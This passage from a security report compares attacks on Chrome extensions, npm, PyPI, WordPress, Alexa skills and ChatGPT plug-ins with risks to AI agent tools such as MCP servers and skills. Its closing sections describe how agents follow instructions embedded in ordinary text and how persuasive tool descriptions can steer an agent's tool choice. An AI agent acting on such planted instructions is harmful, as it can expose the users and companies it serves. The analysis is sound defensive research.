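In November 2020 Google released Manifest V3, a new set of rules for extensions. It requires an extension to contain all its code, so a developer can no longer pass review with a harmless package and then load different code from a server. The change took effect slowly because Google postponed the end of the old rules several times. In July 2023 almost 62% of extensions still followed them.

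Malicious extensions request more permissions than harmless ones. Hsu and colleagues found that the typical malicious extension used four of Chrome's special functions, while the typical harmless one used one. But malicious extensions seldom requested access to every website. Many listed dozens of Google addresses instead. The researchers suspect that attackers were trying to avoid the closer review that requests for access to all sites trigger.

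A company that reviews agent tools more closely when they ask for broad access should expect the same response.

### Trusted extensions that changed hands

Permissions and review offer less protection when an attacker takes over an extension that people already trust. This happened in December 2024 to Cyberhaven, which sells data protection software. An employee received an email that appeared to come from Chrome Web Store support and warned that Google was about to remove Cyberhaven's extension. The employee followed the link and approved access for a malicious application on Google's real authorization page. Security Affairs' *Hacking campaign compromised at least 16 Chrome browser extensions* reports that the employee used multi-factor authentication and Google's Advanced Protection. Neither helped, because the attacker needed the employee's approval rather than the password.

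The attacker then published a harmful version of the extension, which Chrome's automatic updates delivered to users. This version was active for a little over 25 hours, from 1:32 UTC on 25 December to 2:50 UTC on 26 December, according to TechRadar's *Google Chrome extensions targeted by hackers to steal user passwords*. Cyberhaven detected the attack at 23:54 on 25 December and removed the harmful version within an hour. The code therefore stayed active for about two more hours, probably because browsers kept running it until they received a clean update.

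Cyberhaven was one of many victims. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) initially reported at least 16 compromised extensions with over 600,000 users, and later at least 36 with about 2.6 million. These totals include everyone who had the extensions, whether or not they lost data.

Google already required extension developers to use two-step verification, as Chrome Unboxed reported, which guards against simple password theft. In May 2025 it added a control better suited to the Cyberhaven attack. Google's *Verified uploads in the Chrome Web Store* (2025) explains that a developer creates a pair of digital keys, gives the public one to the store and keeps the private one. The store then accepts an update only if the developer has signed it with the private key. A thief who gets into the developer's account but lacks that key cannot publish an update. The control is optional, so it protects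 only users of extensions whose developers have opted in.

It also offers no protection when a developer sells an extension, because the buyer can receive the key with it. QuickLens, a tool for searching with images, had about 7,000 users and a "featured" badge from Google. After it changed owners, a version released on 17 February 2026 removed security settings from the web pages that users visited and ran malicious scripts on them. According to SC Media, the scripts tried to steal cryptocurrency and displayed false instructions, a trick similar to the one in the ClawHavoc skills. ShotBird, a screenshot tool originally from the same developer, also turned malicious after an apparent change of ownership. It had 800 users and was still in the store when The Hacker News (2026) reported the case in March.

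Unlike the harmful update to postmark-mcp, the QuickLens update asked for new permissions, so a reviewer who compared it with the previous version would have had a reason to look closer.

Google's 2026 rules also require developers to tell users if their data handling changes after the extension is installed (Google's *Chrome Web Store policy updates*). This helps users when an honest business changes its plans, but someone who buys an extension to steal data has no reason to comply.

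After sixteen years, Google still struggles with the volume of submissions. In *Chrome Web Store updates*, Bay (2026) wrote in August that a significant increase had lengthened reviews for many publishers, and announced new publication limits. Some of the new submissions exploit interest in AI. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) collected 341 known malicious extensions, 187 of them from earlier reports, and found evidence that attackers use the demand for generative AI to spread them.

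### How npm's login rules changed

npm also dates from January 2010. Its packages are a closer match for agent tools in one respect, because they usually run with all the access of the developer who installs them. A package can also include a script that runs automatically during installation.

Attackers have often reached npm's users through a maintainer's account. In July 2018 an attacker got into the account of a maintainer of ESLint, a popular tool for checking code, who had reused a password. The attacker published a harmful version of an ESLint package that tried to steal other developers' npm tokens, the credentials they use to publish packages. npm responded by cancelling all existing tokens.

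npm had offered two-factor authentication since 2017, but it was optional and few people used it. GitHub, which bought npm in 2020, reported in May 2022 that only 6.44% of npm users had turned it on. By then GitHub had started to make it compulsory. The requirement applied from February 2022 to maintainers of the 100 packages that the most other packages depend on, and from November 2022 to a wider group of important packages.

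In September 2025 an attacker got past this control too. A fake support email persuaded the maintainer of chalk and debug, two very widely used packages, to enter a password and a one-time code on an imitation of npm's website. The attacker immediately used both on the real site and published harmful versions of 18 packages. These packages normally had more than two billion downloads a week combined, according to Aikido, a company that sells security software. The harmful versions were available for only a few hours, so far fewer people installed them.

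About a week later, a malware campaign known as Shai-Hulud began to spread through npm by itself:

1. An attacker published a harmful version of a package from a stolen account.
2. When a developer installed it, a script searched the developer's computer for credentials.
3. If the script found an npm token, it published infected versions of other packages that the developer maintained.
4. Those packages infected more developers, and the process repeated.

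GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages. A second version of the malware infected hundreds more in November.

Two-factor authentication could not stop the third step, because many tokens let software publish without a person present. GitHub therefore limited new publishing tokens to 90 days and, in December 2025, cancelled npm's older "classic" tokens, which never expired. It also encouraged trusted publishing, in which the service that builds a package proves its identity to npm and receives a credential for that one publication. This leaves no publishing token on a developer's computer for a thief to steal. But an attacker who can change the project's source code may still get the build service to publish harmful code through the normal process.

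PyPI, which started in 2003, had a similar weakness. In May 2022 an attacker took over a package called ctx by buying the expired domain of its maintainer's email address and resetting the maintainer's password. PyPI's administrators counted roughly 27,000 downloads of the harmful versions, many of them probably automated. PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023, two years before npm. Since January 2024 it has required everyone who publishes packages to use two-factor authentication.

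### Whether good maintenance makes packages safer

Stronger login rules prevent one kind of attack, but npm packages also contain ordinary mistakes. *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025) compared the security practices of about 146,000 npm packages with their security outcomes. It used Scorecard, a tool that scores a project's repository on practices such as code review.

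Packages with higher scores had fewer known, unfixed vulnerabilities and updated their dependencies sooner. The relationship remained when the researchers compared packages of similar age, size and popularity. This makes it more likely that the practices themselves helped, although the matching can account only for differences the researchers measured.

The findings on individual practices were less clear. Code review, active maintenance and version pinning were all strongly associated with security, but the same practice could be linked to better results on one measure and worse results on another. The researchers left out release signing because Scorecard could not assess it for 97.7% of the projects.

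Fast updates also carry a risk that these measures do not capture. A project that immediately installs every new version gets security fixes early, but it would also have been among the first to install Shai-Hulud. A company can reduce this risk by waiting a few days before installing routine updates, while still installing urgent fixes right away.

### Alexa skills and the first ChatGPT plug-ins

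Alexa skills, which Amazon opened to outside developers in June 2015, resemble remote MCP servers more than browser extensions. The code behind a skill usually runs on a server the developer controls, so Amazon cannot see every change to it.

Lentzsch and colleagues studied 90,194 Alexa skills and, according to Koc and colleagues' summary, found weak vetting, developers who could publish under arbitrary names, and incomplete disclosure of the permissions skills used. They also found that developers could change a skill's server code after Amazon had approved it. For example, a quiz skill could pass review and later start asking users for their phone numbers without any change to its listing.

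Earlier research on Alexa had also shown that an assistant could open a tool the user hadn't chosen. In "skill squatting", an attacker gives a skill a name that speech recognition is likely to confuse with the name of a popular skill. When a user asks for the popular skill, the assistant may open the attacker's instead.

The closest forerunner of today's agent tools is the plug-in system that OpenAI launched for ChatGPT in March 2023. The model decided when to call a plug-in by reading its developer's description. Iqbal and colleagues evaluated several hundred of these plug-ins and, according to Koc and colleagues, raised concerns about security, privacy and safety. These concerns arose mainly because outsiders wrote the plug-ins and the system relied on descriptions in ordinary language. Both conditions also apply to MCP servers, so researchers had identified the basic weakness before MCP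 existed.

OpenAI withdrew the plug-ins in spring 2024, about a year after launch, and directed users to GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT that can also connect to outside services. This switch is not evidence that customers left because of security concerns.

### Why popular plug-ins have more reported flaws

WordPress, the software behind a large share of the world's websites, has supported plug-ins since 2004. *A Demand-Side Viewpoint to Software Vulnerabilities in WordPress Plugins* (Ruohonen, 2019) found 2,629 reported vulnerabilities in 1,657 plug-ins. Those plug-ins are about 3% of the more than 55,000 available. The paper gives the share as about 5%, apparently from dividing the number of vulnerabilities, rather than the number of vulnerable plug-ins, by the total.

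Among plug-ins with at least one known vulnerability, those with more than 100,000 installations were about 45 percentage points more likely than those with fewer than 100 to have more than one. Because this comparison leaves out plug-ins with no known vulnerabilities, it cannot show whether popular plug-ins are more likely to have any.

*The Popularity Hypothesis in Software Security* (Ruohonen and Ramadan, 2025) examined 381,993 packages written in PHP, the language used for WordPress plug-ins. Only 777 packages, or 0.2%, had ever had a reported vulnerability, and these were generally more popular than the rest. But the relationship was weak, as popularity and the number of releases together explained only about 5% of the variation in reported vulnerabilities. An earlier study of Java packages concluded that popularity was not a reliable indicator of security.

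Popular software may have more reported flaws because more people look for them. Suppose two plug-ins each contain 10 flaws. Researchers examine the popular one closely and find 80% of its flaws, while only a few people ever read the other one's code and they find 5%:

- Popular plug-in: 10 × 0.80 = 8 reported flaws
- Obscure plug-in: 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 reported flaws on average

The popular plug-in appears sixteen times worse, although the two are equally flawed and its users are more likely to receive fixes.

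This difference in attention is to be expected, because attackers gain more from a flaw in software that many people use. Ruohonen and Ramadan also note that some funding programmes and large scanning projects select popular packages for security checks. A report about one project can also lead to discoveries in others. Lin and Li (2023), in *A Theory of Open Source Security*, found that after an open-source project disclosed a flaw, projects that depended on it were more likely to report the same type of weakness in their own code. The effect was larger for critical flaws. The extra reports did not mean that those projects had become less secure.

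A company that chooses an MCP server because it has no reported vulnerabilities may be choosing one that nobody has examined. TrendAI's comparison of GitHub stars and security issues avoids much of this problem because it used the same automated audit for popular and obscure servers.

### How long the main controls took

The table lists one failure in each ecosystem and an important control introduced later, though not always in response to that failure.

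| Ecosystem | Launch | Measured failure | Main control that followed | Years from launch to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome extensions | 2010 | A malicious extension had 5.5 million users (2014) | Manifest V3 banned code from outside the package (2020) | 11 |
| npm | 2010 | Self-spreading malware compromised more than 500 packages (September 2025) | GitHub cancelled publishing tokens that never expired (December 2025) | 16 |
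| PyPI | 2003 | Roughly 27,000 downloads of a hijacked package (2022) | Compulsory two-factor authentication for publishers (2024) | About 21 |
| WordPress plug-ins | 2004 | 1,657 plug-ins with reported vulnerabilities (2019) | Optional automatic updates for plug-ins (2020) | 16 |
| Alexa skills | 2015 | Developers could change server code after approval, in a study of 90,194 skills (2021) | Not established | – |

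These intervals make the platforms look slower than they were, because each had weaker controls much earlier. Google was reviewing extensions and removing malware long before 2020, and npm had offered two-factor authentication for eight years before it cancelled the classic tokens.

Agent tools have received some basic controls much sooner than older platforms did. The MCP specification gained an authorization framework within four months of its release, and ClawHub began scanning skills within weeks of its first large malware campaign. Their developers could copy solutions that older platforms had needed years to adopt. But the number of agent tools has grown very quickly, so a few months without a control can still expose many users.

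Security controls also protect nobody until people use them, and adoption is often slow. Most Chrome extensions still followed the old rules almost three years after Manifest V3, and very few npm users turned on two-factor authentication while it was optional. Logins are spreading slowly among remote MCP servers too. Mandatory rules work faster, but platforms delay them partly because they can break older software or drive away volunteer developers.

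### Whether the failures reduced use

None of these ecosystems collapsed after its failures. Hsu and colleagues counted over 1.6 billion active users of Chrome extensions in 2023, though they counted each person once for every extension used. This shows that a platform can survive repeated attacks, but the attacks may still have harmed it.

Many users could not react because they did not know that anything was wrong. About half of the malicious extensions had no ratings, and the rest had a median of almost exactly five stars, the same as harmless extensions with ratings. Weak reactions among consumers may therefore be a poor guide to how a company would react if its security team reads incident reports.

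The number of extensions in the Chrome Web Store fell from about 157,000 in July 2020 to 124,000 in February 2023. On average, 3,775 extensions disappeared each month and 2,687 were added. The sharpest drop came around the announcement of Manifest V3, which suggests that some developers gave up their extensions instead of rewriting them. If so, the fall was a side effect of the security control rather than a reaction to malware. The fall was not permanent. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* puts the total at up to 180,000 in 2025.

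The number of extensions shows how much developers offer, not how much people use. Records of active users would measure use better, and the archive that Hsu and colleagues used has collected them daily since 2020. Researchers could compare user numbers for a compromised extension and for similar extensions before and after the compromise was reported.

A simpler comparison could easily mislead in the Cyberhaven case. The attack became public in the last week of December, when the number of extension users drops every year because people are away from their computers. A researcher who looked only at Cyberhaven's users would see a fall even if nobody had uninstalled the extension. Removals by Google are a separate problem, because they reduce the number of users without any user having decided to leave.

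The studies of WordPress and PHP packages cannot settle the question either. Packages with reported flaws are more popular on average, but this may be because popular packages attract the researchers who find flaws, rather than because users ignore security. To measure how users react to a reported flaw, a study would need to follow each package's installations over time.

### What happened to fears about the cloud

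Business cloud services, though not plug-ins, raised a similar question about whether to trust an outside supplier with company data. Unlike the plug-in ecosystems, they have an official survey of companies' concerns and more than ten years of adoption figures.

In a Eurostat survey of EU companies in early 2014, 39% of those already using the cloud said the risk of a security breach limited their use, the most common reason given (Interoperable Europe, *Security risks limits growth of cloud services*, 2014). The share was 57% among large companies and 38% among small and medium-sized ones (Saran, Computer Weekly, 2014).

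Only 19% of companies used the cloud at the time, so those who used it and named breach risk made up about 7% of all companies:

0.19 × 0.39 = 0.07

The other 81% most often said instead that they did not know enough about cloud computing, according to *Cloud Computing Usage in the EU*, a copy of Eurostat's 2014 release. The recent surveys about AI and agents show the same split between companies that have not started and those trying to expand.

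In France, however, companies that used the cloud were more likely to name high costs (37%) than uncertainty about security (31%) as a limit on their use, according to *Slow emergence of cloud computing in companies in 2014*, from the national statistics office, Insee.

Cloud use then grew strongly. Eurostat's *Cloud computing services used by more than one out of four enterprises* (2018) reports that 26% of companies bought cloud services in 2018. By 2025 the share was 53% overall, 85% among large companies and 52% among small and medium-sized ones (Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026)). That is roughly triple the 2014 share, whether that share is taken as 19% or as the 17.8% given in the current series (BTA's *Bulgaria Records Lowest Share of Enterprises Using Paid Cloud Computing Services* (2026)). The current figure is probably lower because it leaves out the United Kingdom, which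 has since left the EU.

Large companies were the most worried about breaches in 2014, yet their use of the cloud grew by 21 percentage points over the next four years, more than that of smaller companies. Their use might have grown even faster without this concern, because large companies have more to gain from the cloud and more staff who can set it up.

A count of users also misses the caution that the survey measured. Everyone in the 39% already used the cloud and reported limiting that use. Suppose 100 companies keep their email in the cloud, and 39 of them keep customer records out of it because they fear a breach. All 100 count as cloud users, and the count stays at 100 even if 20 of the 39 later move their records to the cloud.

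Companies seem to have extended their use of cloud services. In 2014, 66% of cloud users relied on these services for email and 53% for storing files. By 2025, those shares were 85% and 72%. Some companies may have become less worried, and others may have decided that the benefits were worth the risk. Cloud suppliers may also have improved their security because customers demanded it, in which case the concern helped make the later growth possible. The adoption figures are consistent with all of these explanations.

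The cloud's history gives good reason to think that companies may adopt agents despite stating security concerns about them. Those concerns still matter because they may delay a project or keep the most sensitive data out of it.

### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

Agents differ most from earlier plug-in platforms in that they can follow instructions in ordinary text. Manifest V3 works because a browser can separate code from the content of a web page and refuse to run code that did not come with the extension. An agent has no such boundary between instructions and content, and a platform that banned all outside text would also prevent the agent from reading email or searching the web.

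Checks before publication can therefore reveal less about a skill than about an extension. Koc and colleagues distinguish a skill's files, the tools it expects to use, and the agent's behavior at runtime. None of the three scanners they studied fully observes that runtime behavior.

Chrome gives each extension its own permissions, but a skill's scripts normally run with the agent's full access, much as npm packages run with the developer's. A company that wants separate permissions for each MCP server has to add them itself, using a system such as AgentBound.

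A person decides whether to install a browser extension, but an agent may choose between tools many times a day and sometimes installs them itself. Skill squatting on Alexa, an early attack on this kind of automated choice, relied on skill names that sound alike. An attacker who can write a persuasive tool description has far more ways to influence the agent's choice.

Evidence from earlier plug-in ecosystems is most reliable about the developers of the tools. Developers of agent tools can lose their accounts, sell their projects or stop maintaining them, just as developers of extensions and packages do. Hsu and colleagues found that 60% of Chrome extensions had never received an update, and that half of the extensions that researchers found vulnerable in 2021 were still in the store with the same flaws two years later. Coding agents still install retired MCP servers, which have the same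 problem.

Companies get many MCP servers from npm, so npm's security affects agents directly. If an attacker steals the npm account of a server's maintainer, a harmful update can reach agents just as it would reach users of any other npm package. GitHub's stronger publishing rules make that theft harder, but they would not have stopped postmark-mcp, whose developer published the harmful version from their own account.
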